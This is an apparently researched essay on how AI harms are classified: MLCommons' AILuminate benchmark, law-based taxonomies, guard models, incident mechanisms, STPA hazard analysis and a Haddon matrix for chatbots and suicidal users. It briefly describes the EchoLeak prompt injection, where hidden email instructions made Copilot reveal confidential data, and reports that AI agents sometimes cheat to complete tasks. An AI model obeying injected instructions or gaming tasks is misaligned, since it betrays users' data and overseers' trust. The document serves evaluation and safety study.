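The number of categories fell because elections became part of specialised advice. MLCommons paid suppliers for new prompts to get the variety that templates had lacked. It keeps the official set secret so that developers can't train their models to pass it. Ghosh and colleagues combined several judges because a single one might favour systems from its own developer. They tuned the combination to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it tends to flag safe ones as unsafe. The same combination also judges the reference models, which cancels out much of the effect on grades.

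The later version dropped the typical user, someone with no harmful purpose who might still set off an unsafe response. Version 0.5 had 5,040 prompts for such users, and these were the closest match in either version to the parent with a question about painkillers.

The new way of computing the overall grade can also hide a bad category. Suppose the reference system fails 2% of prompts in every category, and a chatbot fails 1% in eleven categories and 10% in the twelfth. The chatbot's overall failure rate is 1.75%, slightly better than the reference, so AILuminate would grade it "Good". Version 0.5 would rate the same chatbot high risk overall, because it fails five times as often as the reference in one category. AILuminate does grade the twelfth category "Poor", but a buyer who looks only at the overall grade would miss that.

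The twelve categories have stayed the same since then. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons has released a draft benchmark that uses the same hazard taxonomy to test jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A fixed list makes it easier to measure how much an attack weakens a system, because the subjects are the same with and without the attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in standard use, but safety fell for every model tested when people tried to jailbreak it.

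### Building a taxonomy from laws and company policies

The MLCommons group started from existing taxonomies and its own criteria. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) instead starts from the rules that developers already have to follow, using rules from the European Union, the United States and China and the policies of AI companies. The researchers manually extracted the risks named in each document, brought different wordings under common terms, and arranged the results in a hierarchy.

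*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark that uses this taxonomy, puts the number of source documents at 8 government frameworks and 16 policies from 9 companies. The hierarchy has four levels:

| Level | Number of categories |
|---|---|
| 1, the broadest | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 45 |
| 4, the most specific | 314 |

The four broadest categories are system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

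A compliance officer can trace a category in a topic-based taxonomy back to the documents that mention it, which makes a failed test easier to act on. The common terms also let researchers compare what different governments and companies prohibit. The top level gives readers a summary, while the bottom level lets engineers look for specific weaknesses.

But a more detailed taxonomy needs more test prompts. At AILuminate's rate of 1,000 official prompts per category, testing all 314 categories would take 314,000 prompts. A taxonomy built this way also contains only risks that some government or company has already written down. Its makers can update it only after the rules change, and the rule-makers may themselves be slow to notice a new kind of harm.

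### Safety filters that use the same lists

Developers can place a safety classifier, also called a guard model, between a chatbot and its users. The classifier labels each prompt or response as safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, gives the type of violation, such as "criminal planning" in Llama Guard. The developer can then block all unsafe responses or only those on certain topics. An app for adult fiction might allow sexual content that a homework helper would block.

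Benchmark builders use the same classifiers to grade responses. Ghosh and colleagues considered Llama Guard and three other guard models when they assembled AILuminate's judge. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the free demonstration version uses Llama Guard to sort prompts into hazard categories. This overlap is convenient for developers because, if a chatbot does badly on privacy, they can adjust the part of the filter that deals with privacy and run the test again.

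The overlap between tests and filters also creates risks. MLCommons keeps the details of its official judge secret because a developer could otherwise install it as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system. And if the test and the filter share a list of hazards, the filter will let through any hazard missing from the list, and the test won't reveal the failure.

### Does a topic describe how people get hurt?

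A news report about a bombing and a recipe for a bomb have the same topic, but only the recipe would help a bomber much. Critics of topic lists can reasonably object that topics don't themselves cause injury, and that a taxonomy of harm should describe how the injury happens.

AILuminate's definitions partly address this. A response may describe violent crime or give facts about it, and fails only if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" the crime, so a news report about a crime passes. Most of the crime categories and the self-harm category use the same wording. These categories therefore combine a topic with a simple account of how a response could contribute to harm.

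However, this account covers only people who want to hurt someone or themselves and get help or encouragement from a chatbot, not people who come to harm by trusting a wrong answer. Vidgen and colleagues left accidental injury out of the self-harm category and planned to put it under specialised advice, which AILuminate grades by checking for disclaimers. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark does not test, and testing for it would take away some of the simplicity that its builders value.

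Some prompts are dangerous only when certain people ask them. Vidgen and colleagues give the example of a question about which games 15-year-old boys like, which a parent buying a present might ask, but so might an adult who wants to abuse a child. They left such prompts out. Classifying by topic can't distinguish the two users, but neither could classifying along any other axis if the grader sees only the question. The test would have to supply more information about the user.

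### Prompts and responses that fit two topics

Hateful threats of violence fit two categories, and so does a terrorist's request for a chemical weapon. In version 0.5, the group tried to write prompts that fitted only one category, so that each failure would indicate one problem and be counted once. As a result, its prompts about chemical and biological weapons left out terrorism, even though much of the danger from these weapons comes from terrorists.

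Grading is easier in AILuminate because the graders don't have to choose which category's rules a response breaks. They fail a response if it breaks the rules of any category, and the scoring system counts the failure against the category of the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues describe a prompt about defamation that elicits a response containing no defamation but helping with a non-violent crime. The failure still lowers the defamation grade.

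The overall failure rate is correct in such cases, so the objection matters little for comparisons between models. It matters more to developers, who may spend time fixing a defamation problem they don't have. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that future versions could identify the hazard in the response. Vidgen and colleagues had also considered allowing several category labels per prompt, so that one prompt could be labeled as both terrorism and chemical weapons.

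### Harms that have no topic

AILuminate tests one prompt and one response at a time, so MLCommons limits it to hazards in the content of a single response and excludes those that need a longer conversation. Vidgen and colleagues explain that longer conversations are difficult to test because the user's second message realistically depends on the chatbot's first reply, so every test branches and becomes hard to grade automatically.

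That is mostly a limit of the test format. An evaluator could hold a 20-message conversation about self-harm and still file it under self-harm. But some harms build up even though no single message is about a forbidden subject. If a lonely user gradually stops seeing friends because a chatbot is always available, every message might be friendly and fall outside all twelve categories.

Topics fit AI agents even less well, because the damage can come from an action. Suppose an AI agent asked to book one flight books three, or emails a customer's itinerary to the wrong person. Emailing the itinerary would count as a privacy failure, but booking extra flights has no obvious category. In June 2025, MLCommons (2025) announced a separate project with AI companies and universities to write a reliability standard for AI agents, rather than trying to extend its list to cover such cases. Its Agentic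 Product Maturity Ladder takes one task at a time, such as booking flights, and tests whether the AI agent can do it. According to MLCommons, later stages test whether the agent keeps to the task, protects confidential information, acts at the user's direction and resists attack.

Other testers have begun to mix topics with kinds of behaviour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company, reports how often attackers get help with chemical or biological weapons and how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% on the chemical test, 6.2% on the biological test and 8.0% on cheating. An AI agent can cheat on a task about any subject, so the cheating result wouldn't fit naturally into a list of topics.

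A system can also work as intended and still be wrong for its setting. Vidgen and colleagues tested only chats between adults and a general-purpose assistant, and they warn that a good result does not carry over to therapy, education or customer service. An assistant in a doctor's office needs different standards from one that helps novelists. They propose a separate benchmark for each use, which keeps the topics but makes the setting a separate choice.

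MLCommons now has a broader plan, the AI Reliability Map, in which topics are only part of the problem. The map has five rows for the kinds of rule a system should follow: functionality, data protection, product safety, frontier safety (weapons and cyberattacks) and psychosocial limits. Two columns separate ordinary use from malicious attack. MLCommons places its safety and jailbreak benchmarks in only some of the ten cells.

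## The case for classifying by the pathway to harm

The two columns of the AI Reliability Map sort failures partly by how they happen. A chatbot that misleads an honest user needs different fixes from one that an attacker has tricked. Some researchers would go further and classify harms mainly by the pathway to harm, the sequence of events and conditions that leads from an AI system to a harm.

In the painkiller case, the overdose could come from the chatbot's arithmetic, a false dosage table on a website, or a parent mismeasuring the correct dose. An evaluator would have to look for each cause differently. Arithmetic questions could expose a chatbot that calculates badly, and a planted web page could expose one that copies false figures. Grading the chatbot's responses would not expose the parent's mistake, because the response was correct.

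### Six mechanisms drawn from incident reports

Hoffmann (2025) makes this argument in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's collection of more than 1,200 real incidents and near misses. Hoffmann, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, identifies six mechanisms of harm, three intentional and three unintentional.

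| Mechanism | What leads to the harm | An incident | A protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people, mostly women and girls | Bans on such systems |
| AI misuse | A user turns a system to a harm its developer didn't intend | Forum users made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with ElevenLabs' software | Limits on outputs and access |
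| Attack on an AI system | Someone defeats the system's security | Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained instructions for crimes | Backup checks in case one part is compromised |
| AI failure | The system makes errors or produces biased results | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for over 19% of the people in a programme | Testing, and appeals to a human |
| Failure of human oversight | People supervising the system don't catch its mistakes | British authorities cancelled visas after staff accepted false accusations of cheating | Better interfaces, though bias in reviewers remains an unsolved problem |
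| Integration harm | A working system has bad side effects in its setting | Gunfire alerts in Chicago took police away from emergency calls | An impact assessment before deployment |

In the British case, the testing organisation ETS used voice-recognition software to find people who had taken an English test for someone else. The software flagged 97% of recordings over three years. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, but they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. An accuracy test could have revealed that the software flagged too many recordings. To reveal that the reviewers were missing its errors, someone would have had to give them wrongly flagged recordings and count how many they cleared.

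The harm in the Chicago case is harder to find by testing the software. Gunfire alerts led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers took longer to reach people who had called 911. This could have happened even if the system had identified every gunshot correctly.

Hoffmann derived the mechanisms by looking for patterns in what happened between deployment and harm in more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated with its 2023 harm framework. Those incidents weren't a random sample, so Hoffmann then sorted 200 chosen at random. AI failures contributed to 89 of them. In 48, Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design, because outsiders usually can't see which model a harmful app contains or what its developer intended. An incident can fall into more than one category.

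The second sample is reassuring about the categories' coverage. It is weaker evidence that other people could apply them, since Hoffmann both devised and applied them and reports no measure of agreement with a second coder. The 48 undecided cases, nearly a quarter of the sample, are also a problem for the argument. Hoffmann separates misuse from harm by design so that policymakers know whether to act against users or developers, and they can't determine that from the record in these cases.

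Intent is a spectrum too. A developer may ignore a harm that anyone could have foreseen, without exactly wanting it to happen. Hoffmann counts such borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, which somewhat inflates the finding that most incidents were unintentional.

The database depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories, so its 89 AI failures don't show that failures cause 45% of AI harm. Hoffmann suspects that integration harm in particular is under-reported. Harms that build up slowly, such as the effects of AI companions on human relationships, rarely appear as incidents. The lonely user who gradually stops seeing friends would be missing from both this database and AILuminate's topics.

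### Entity, intent and timing

Hoffmann's categories combine several questions in one label. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) separate these questions in *The AI Risk Repository*. The repository, based at MIT, collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Its causal taxonomy classifies each risk by who or what causes it, whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The researchers had enough information to code 1,480 of the risks.

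| Axis | Shares of risks | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI system 42%, human 38% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | 25% |

Crossing the three axes gives 27 combinations. The most common, with 18% of the risks, is a human acting intentionally after deployment, such as a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. The next, with 14%, is an AI system causing an unintended outcome after deployment. 8% of the risks are classified as "other" on all three axes.

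These are shares of what people have written about, and they don't measure how often anything happens. A danger that many frameworks describe appears in the repository many times. Slattery and colleagues also say they did not capture likelihood or severity.

They kept causes separate from their other taxonomy, which sorts risks by domain, because some of the frameworks they reviewed dealt with how risks arise and others with the consequences. Neither set of categories could cover what the other covered. Injury statisticians had done something similar by giving cause and intent separate codes.

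The painkiller case shows how much the coding depends on where a report begins its account of the harm. If the report describes a chatbot giving a wrong dose, a coder would probably choose AI, unintentional and after deployment. If it describes an engineer choosing poor medical training data, the coding for the same overdose becomes human, unintentional and before deployment. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as the source document presented it, usually with one coder per risk, and they have not tested whether outsiders would code risks the same way.

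Their timing axis divides events at the AI system's deployment rather than by the phases of an injury, so a wrong dose, the overdose and the advice about a vomiting child all fall after deployment.

### Finding the cause when an AI agent goes wrong

AI agents make the pathway longer, because a model's mistake can pass through several tools before it affects anyone. The framework by Ezell and colleagues divides that pathway into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Suppose the AI agent from the last section books three flights when the user wanted one. The causes in the right-hand column are invented.

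| Type | Factors | How three bookings could happen |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), scaffolding (code that connects the model to its tools) | The scaffolding cuts off the airline's confirmation message |
| Contextual | How the task is defined, tools, information | The airline's website responds slowly |
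| Cognitive error | Observation, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action | The agent overlooks the first booking and tries again |

The types form a chain in which system and contextual factors make a cognitive error more likely, and the error comes closest to the incident. "Cognitive" describes observable behaviour here and doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person. The line between system and contextual factors can blur, and Ezell and colleagues let an analyst put a factor in both categories if that helps to find a remedy.

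Their case study is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Public information shows that the scaffolding didn't filter the malicious instructions, but not whether Copilot mistook them for the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two errors may need different remedies.

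Copilot's logs, including its written reasoning, might settle that, but news-based incident databases don't contain them and companies may not keep them for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

Evaluators can identify causes more easily than investigators can. An evaluator who hides an instruction in a test email knows it is there, can keep every log, and can rerun the test without it. If the agent leaks data only when the email contains the instruction, the evaluator has established a contextual cause. The evaluator would still need the developer's help to establish which part of the training made the agent vulnerable.

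### Following an output through a clinic

A pathway can also continue past the AI system to the people who use it. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) divides this pathway into five stages for healthcare, each with a "gate" where someone can intercept the problem.

| Stage | Example of a problem | Question at the gate | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream vulnerability | Developers use past spending as a measure of medical need | Are the target and the data valid? | Delay deployment and revise the data |
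| AI behaviour | The system gives a wrong answer with false confidence | Is the system reliable in this clinic? | Restrict it or return to an earlier version |
| Human and workflow response | Staff have no time to check the output | Can users exercise real oversight? | Redesign alerts and decide who checks |
| Decision or system effect | Extra referrals overwhelm specialists | Can the service absorb the effects? | Change the threshold or add staff |
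| Downstream harm | A patient suffers an injury or a delay | Do incident reports let people learn? | Contain the problem, investigate, withdraw the system if necessary |

The fourth row includes harm from correct outputs. A screening system might find more genuine cases and refer so many patients that the sickest wait longer. A benchmark that scored the system's diagnoses would show an improvement.

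Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in 16 Kenyan clinics that shows why the stages need separate measurements. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, or 7.8%. Of those recommendations, 67 reached the final medical record. In 118 encounters, the system fully removed an existing risk. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the system.

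A test of outputs alone would have produced only the 7.8% figure. That figure is still useful, because clinicians elsewhere may catch fewer mistakes. In another randomised study, advice from a deliberately biased AI system lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them explanations of the system's predictions did not significantly reduce this effect.

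There is less evidence for the gates than for the hazards they are meant to catch. Nobody has tested the full scheme prospectively, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin chose literature to illustrate the pathway rather than searching systematically. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence that such governance processes reduce harm to patients.

### A hazard analysis, step by step

Safety engineers have a more general method for tracing such pathways before anything goes wrong. In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed a model that treats safety as a control problem. Components can all work and still interact dangerously, so preventing each one from failing isn't enough. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) turns this model into a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

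Suppose a pharmacy chain offers parents a chatbot that calculates doses of children's medicine. A separate program, the dose checker, compares each dose with a table of limits and can hold a reply until a pharmacist has looked at it.

The analysis begins with losses, outcomes that the people involved find unacceptable. One loss is that a medicine injures a child (L1), and another is that a child suffers because treatment comes too late (L2). Losses in STPA can be broader than harms and may include a failed mission or unhappy customers.

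The analyst then names hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst circumstances, and that the system's designers can do something about. Here there are two:

- H1: the service gives a parent a dose above the safe limit for the child (L1).
- H2: the service leaves a parent without a dose that the child needs (L2).

"The chatbot gets its sums wrong" doesn't belong on this list of hazards because it is a cause. The *STPA Handbook* warns that naming particular causes this early makes analysts overlook others. The analyst also restates each hazard as a safety constraint, such as "the service must not give a dose above the limit." A further constraint applies if the first one fails. The service must detect that it has given too high a dose and tell the parent what to do.

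Second, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The pharmacist, at the top, sets the limits and decides on held replies. The dose checker, below, controls which of the chatbot's replies reach the parent. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Every controller has a process model, the information about the situation that it uses to make decisions. For the checker, this is a stored age and weight. Drawing the diagram can reveal a flaw immediately. In this one, the pharmacist gets no feedback about what dose the parent actually gave.

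Third, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard. For the checker's action of holding a reply, the possibilities are:

| Way the action can be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it | The checker releases a reply with ten times the correct dose | H1 |
| The controller takes it when it shouldn't | The checker holds a correct reply while a child is in severe pain | H2 |
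| Wrong time | The checker holds the reply after the parent has read the figure on screen | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The hold expires before the pharmacist has looked, and the reply goes out | H1 |

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. For example, a parent might enter a child's weight as 26, meaning pounds, on a form that records it as 26 kilograms. The chatbot then calculates a dose about 2.2 times too high, and the checker approves it because the dose is right for a 26-kilogram child. Neither program has malfunctioned. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives as a reason to use STPA for AI that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

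*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes how a spacecraft crashed while landing. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a false signal that it had touched down, so the computer switched off the thrusters while it was still in the air.

In other scenarios, the action is safe but has no effect. For example, the pharmacist may spot the error but send a correction after the parent has closed the app. Analysts can turn each scenario into a test, for instance by entering weights in pounds or closing the app before the correction arrives. A writer given the heading "medical advice" might think of these tests too, but would have to do so without help from the heading.

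### STPA on three AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried the method on two systems still in development, a Dutch one for predicting sepsis in premature babies and a Canadian algorithm for adjusting insulin doses automatically. They also tried it on tools that artists use to generate images for storyboards. The lead author carried out the analyses using documents and input from people who built or used such systems, including eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image tools.

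The four steps worked, with some changes. The researchers found that an AI system's place in the control structure can shift. The sepsis alert is advice if doctors may ignore it, but it effectively controls their decisions if the hospital requires them to follow it. The researchers also added a type of loss scenario for systems whose capabilities change after an update or retraining, so that old safeguards no longer fit.

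Many of the unsafe control actions were ordinary malfunctions, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. Others came from poor design choices, misuse, or bad communication between teams. In one scenario for the image tools, the person responsible for safety requirements had no time to review the training data before launch. An evaluator couldn't find that problem using a list of prompts sorted by topic.

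The best example for the pathway view is a clinician who misdiagnoses a baby after misunderstanding the sepsis alert. Rismani and colleagues argue that an audit of the alert's accuracy or fairness could find acceptable performance and miss this hazard. That seems right, but they did not run such an audit for comparison, or have a second team look for hazards using a topic list. Their study is good evidence that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but much weaker evidence that STPA finds more hazards than other methods.

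Classifying by pathway doesn't replace a list of harms. Rismani and colleagues recommend using existing taxonomies to identify losses in the first step, since an analyst who never considers loss of privacy won't trace any pathways to it. The analyst's values and assumptions also affect every later step.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to advanced AI, with the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to AI tools that carry out safety analyses, and identifies hazards such as emailing a report that contains unresolved errors.

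The effort required is a serious obstacle. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive, dependent on experts, and used mainly where lives are at stake, as in aviation. Each analysis also applies to only one system in one setting. The pharmacy would have to redo part of its analysis if it replaced the pharmacist with a second chatbot, whereas MLCommons can run the same 12,000 prompts on any chatbot.

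### Unknown causes, several causes and hidden intent

Critics can fairly say that a classification is of little use if nobody can fill it in. Hoffmann's 48 undecided cases and the open questions about EchoLeak support them. The problem is worst for anyone counting past incidents. Evaluators who design a test know at least part of the pathway, because they choose the false web page or the wrong unit in advance. However, such tests cover only the pathways somebody thought of, and topic lists have the same weakness.

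Most incidents have more than one cause. People often attack an AI system to misuse it, and a flawed model does more damage when its supervisors are inattentive. Hoffmann allows several labels per incident, which keeps information about each cause but makes the totals harder to interpret. Slattery and colleagues allow one value per axis, which gives simpler totals but puts interactions between people and AI under "other". Several labels are better for designing tests, because an evaluator may need to test the flawed model and the inattentive supervisor together.

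Intent is the hardest part to judge from outside, but evaluators often don't need to judge it. In a test, they can specify what a simulated user wants. For developers and companies, it may be enough to ask who could have prevented the harm, as analysts do in STPA when they map who controls what. A regulator deciding on punishment would still need to know what the developer or company intended.

Some protections, like airbags, work whatever the cause. The pharmacy's dose checker should stop a tenfold overdose whether it came from bad training data, a false web page or faulty arithmetic. An evaluator can test the checker with wrong doses without knowing what caused them. But the checker can't help a parent who is told the correct dose and measures it wrongly, so the evaluator needs to know where in the pathway each protection takes effect.

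## The case for borrowing the injury-prevention matrix

An evaluator can use a Haddon matrix to record where each protection takes effect, and can put tests in the same table. For the pharmacy chatbot, a test that feeds wrong doses to the dose checker goes in the cell for the AI system before the overdose. If nobody has tested what the service tells a parent whose child has already swallowed too much, the cell for the AI system after the overdose stays empty, which makes the gap visible.

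A list of topics wouldn't reveal this gap, because the "medical advice" category has its 200 prompts whether or not any of them concern a child who is already ill. It also wouldn't reveal a topic that nobody thought to list. Crossing two axes produces combinations that nobody has to think of first. Three phases and four columns make twelve cells, and the evaluator has to fill each one or explain why it is empty.

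### What an empty cell can reveal

This argument works only if the two axes leave little out. Once an evaluator has defined the event, every factor takes effect before, during or after it, so the phases cover the possibilities well. The columns are less certain to do so. *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response* (Salio, Pirisi and colleagues, 2022) notes that users can rename the factors to suit their subject. This lets evaluators use the matrix for AI, but one who picks the wrong columns could miss a danger as easily as one who picks the wrong topics.

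Some empty cells also have to correspond to dangers worth testing. The review of sports injury studies found at least one useful gap, the missing rule changes for the post-event phase. When Salio and colleagues planned emergency treatment posts for war zones, their ten experts drew up 148 elements, sorted them into the twelve cells and marked ten as priorities. The researchers then applied what they call a reverse matrix to the preparation phase and also found gaps, in knowledge and evidence. *Profile and risk factors in farmer injuries* sorts published risk factors into the same twelve cells, with sprayers under the agent and farming culture under the social environment.

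None of these projects had a comparison group. Salio and colleagues advise evaluating the reverse matrix further. They credit much of the analysis to their panel's knowledge, and the same ten people might have noticed the same gaps in an ordinary discussion. So there is reasonable evidence that people can find gaps with the matrix, but little that they find more than they would without it.

A filled cell can mislead too. If an evaluator writes one weak test in every cell, the table looks complete.

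### Has anyone used the matrix for AI?

Injury researchers have come closest to using the matrix for AI evaluation in their work on automated driving. Ryerson, Miller and Winston (2018), in *Edge conditions and crash-avoidance roles*, argued that the matrix needs modifying for self-driving cars, because drivers and technology will share the job of preventing a crash. Injury researchers have since drawn a version for cars that don't need a driver ready to take over. It splits the vehicle into software and hardware, and the physical environment into roads and communications networks. They suggest using this table to work through possible crashes and produce test cases for designers. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy* mentions the Haddon matrix when discussing incidents to which people, roads or other vehicles contributed alongside the automated system.

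These are proposals for cars, which still injure people with mechanical energy, so most of the original table carries over. Chatbots require more adaptation.

Researchers who study online harm have mostly sorted it by type. For example, the framework in Stanford University's *New Report Explores Evolving Landscape of Digital Youth Wellbeing* separates bullying from exposure to harmful content and from the loss of healthy activities. Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* reports that participants in a later workshop on chatbots stressed the difference between harmful outcomes, the mechanisms that produce them, and the user's social and developmental context. These distinctions are closer to Haddon's columns, but they leave out his phases.

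AI ethicists have their own matrices. *ECHO* (2025) describes tables that cross problems such as unrepresentative data with the groups of people affected, and list possible harms in the cells. These tables can show that a group has been neglected, but not that a phase has. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of 21 chatbot interventions, does map safety practices across three phases and marks the gaps, but the phases are stages in making and running a product: technical design, development and validation, and delivery and monitoring. A user's whole crisis, including its aftermath, would fall in the last phase.

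No published AI safety evaluation appears to organise its tests by the Haddon matrix. Researchers borrowing from safety engineering have instead used hazard analysis, as Rismani and colleagues did with STPA.

### Twelve cells for a user in suicidal crisis

More than 1.2 million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts or mental distress, according to *GenAI can contribute to suicidal desires* (2026), an opinion piece in the Tampa Bay Times by professors who train therapists and study AI. This figure measures exposure rather than harm, and many of those conversations may help. But if ChatGPT mishandled its conversations with one in every thousand of these people, that would affect about 1,200 people a week.

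The matrix below is original and does not come from a published test plan. Clinicians would need to review it before anyone used it. It concerns an adult who uses a general chatbot.

The event is the acute crisis. It begins when the user tells the chatbot that they intend to end their life, and it ends when they are out of immediate danger or have made an attempt. An event can last for some time. Salio and colleagues, for example, chose one that ran from the opening of a treatment post to its closure or relocation.

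The host is the user. The second column, where Haddon put the vehicle, contains the AI system, meaning the model and its safety filters. What corresponds to energy is a separate question. The digital setting is the rest of the app, including its notifications, links and memory of past conversations. The social setting includes family, clinicians, crisis services and the company's staff.

A good reason to separate the AI system from the app is that changing the software around a model can change what happens even when the model stays the same. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that any test result applies to a whole configuration: the model, the software around it, the environment and the user.

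| Phase | Column | What can matter | Possible test | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Host | Isolation, earlier crises, willingness to ask for help | After a month, do lonely users see friends less often than similar people without the chatbot? | User study |
| Pre-event | AI system | A model that drifts into agreeing with hopeless remarks | A simulated user grows more hopeless over 50 messages. Does the chatbot start to agree? | Long conversation |
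| Pre-event | Digital setting | Notifications, memory, default settings | Does the app keep urging a user to return after they say the chats make them feel worse? | Product test |
| Pre-event | Social setting | What relatives and clinicians know about the chatbot | Can they predict how it will respond in a crisis? | User study |
| Event | Host | Ability to read and act while in distress | Do people who have lived through a crisis find the chatbot's advice easy to follow? | User study |
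| Event | AI system | The reply to a stated intention | Does the chatbot refuse to help with self-harm and direct the user to a person? | Single message, then long conversation |
| Event | Digital setting | Crisis links, transfer to a human | Does the link open a working local service in every country where the app is available? | Product test |
| Event | Social setting | Whether anyone answers | By arrangement with a crisis service, how long do test contacts wait? | Product test |
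| Post-event | Host | Treatment, continuing risk | A month later, have users who accepted a referral received care? | Follow-up after harm |
| Post-event | AI system | The response to a returning user | A simulated user returns after surviving an attempt. Does the chatbot encourage medical care and contact with other people? | Long conversation |
| Post-event | Digital setting | Ways to report a problem, saved records | Can a user or relative report a harmful reply and hear back from a person? | Product test |
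| Post-event | Social setting | Investigation and learning | After a serious incident, did the company find the cause and change the product? | Follow-up after harm |

A single-message refusal test covers only part of one of the twelve cells, because a model that refuses at first may comply after 30 messages. AILuminate's 1,000 official prompts on suicide and self-harm all fall in the AI-system column, since each test consists of one prompt and one response, and adding more prompts like them would not fill any other column. A single-message test could reach a second cell if it graded support instead of refusal and the simulated user mentioned a recent suicide attempt.

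Long conversations cover all three cells in the AI-system column. *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents* (2025) similarly proposes tracking a simulated patient's risk factors during a counselling session with an AI therapist and looking for unsafe changes. Simulated patients may not behave like people in a real crisis, but evaluators can't ethically put real people into one.

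The remaining nine cells require other methods. User studies reach three of them, product tests four, and follow-up two.

Some of these cells already matter to policymakers. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends laws that target design features rather than content. Design features such as notifications and default settings belong in the digital setting. In the post-event row, Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* calls for a clear way for users to report harmful responses, deadlines for replies, and human review of high-risk complaints. An evaluator could test all three by submitting complaints and timing the answers.

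The pre-event social cell is easy to overlook because it concerns people who may never open the app. Chatbots detect, evaluate and respond to these risks in different and often opaque ways (Partnership on AI, 2026), so a therapist might reasonably but wrongly assume that a client's chatbot will mention a crisis line.

The event row shows why a good reply isn't enough. In a Psychiatric Times (2025) interview about chatbots and suicide, Dr Whiteside said chatbots should act less like therapists and more like bridges to human support. If the link in the chatbot's reply is broken or nobody answers, the user is still alone, even though a grader who read only the conversation would give the chatbot full marks.

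When someone dies, their relatives suffer too, even if they never used the chatbot. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore distinguishes affected people from the user. An evaluator could draw a second matrix with a relative as the host, and most of its useful tests would probably be in the bottom row.

### How the choice of event changes the table

Runyan's rule that the event needs a definition matters a great deal here. The acute crisis is one choice, but an evaluator could also choose the first time the user mentions suicidal thoughts, or an attempt. Two of the four tests below would then change rows:

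| What the evaluator tests | If the event is the first mention | If the event is the acute crisis | If the event is an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of a lonely user's first month with the chatbot | Pre-event | Pre-event | Pre-event |
| Reply to a user with suicidal thoughts but no intention to act | Post-event | Pre-event | Pre-event |
| Reply to a stated intention to act | Post-event | Event | Pre-event |
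| Reply to a user who has survived an attempt | Post-event | Post-event | Post-event |

An evaluator who defined the event as the user's first mention of suicide could run hundreds of ordinary crisis prompts and report excellent post-event coverage without testing anything that happens after an injury. If the event is a suicide attempt, most of those prompts move to the pre-event row. The event row then contains little that a chatbot can affect, because the user may not be typing and the people nearby matter more.

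None of these choices is wrong. The acute crisis suits a general chatbot because that is when its replies can most directly affect what the user does. The makers of an app for early support might prefer the first mention. But evaluators can't compare the empty cells in two tables that use different events.

Naming the rows after the event makes it harder to forget which event was chosen. *Preventing overdoses involving stimulants*, the protocol for a study that adapts the matrix to drug overdoses, calls its phases "pre-overdose", "overdose" and "post-overdose". The rows above could likewise be named "before the crisis", "during the crisis" and "after the crisis".

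### Test questions from Haddon's ten strategies

Haddon's ten strategies can generate tests as well, because each describes a kind of protection that an evaluator can look for. Six of them fit the same chatbot fairly easily:

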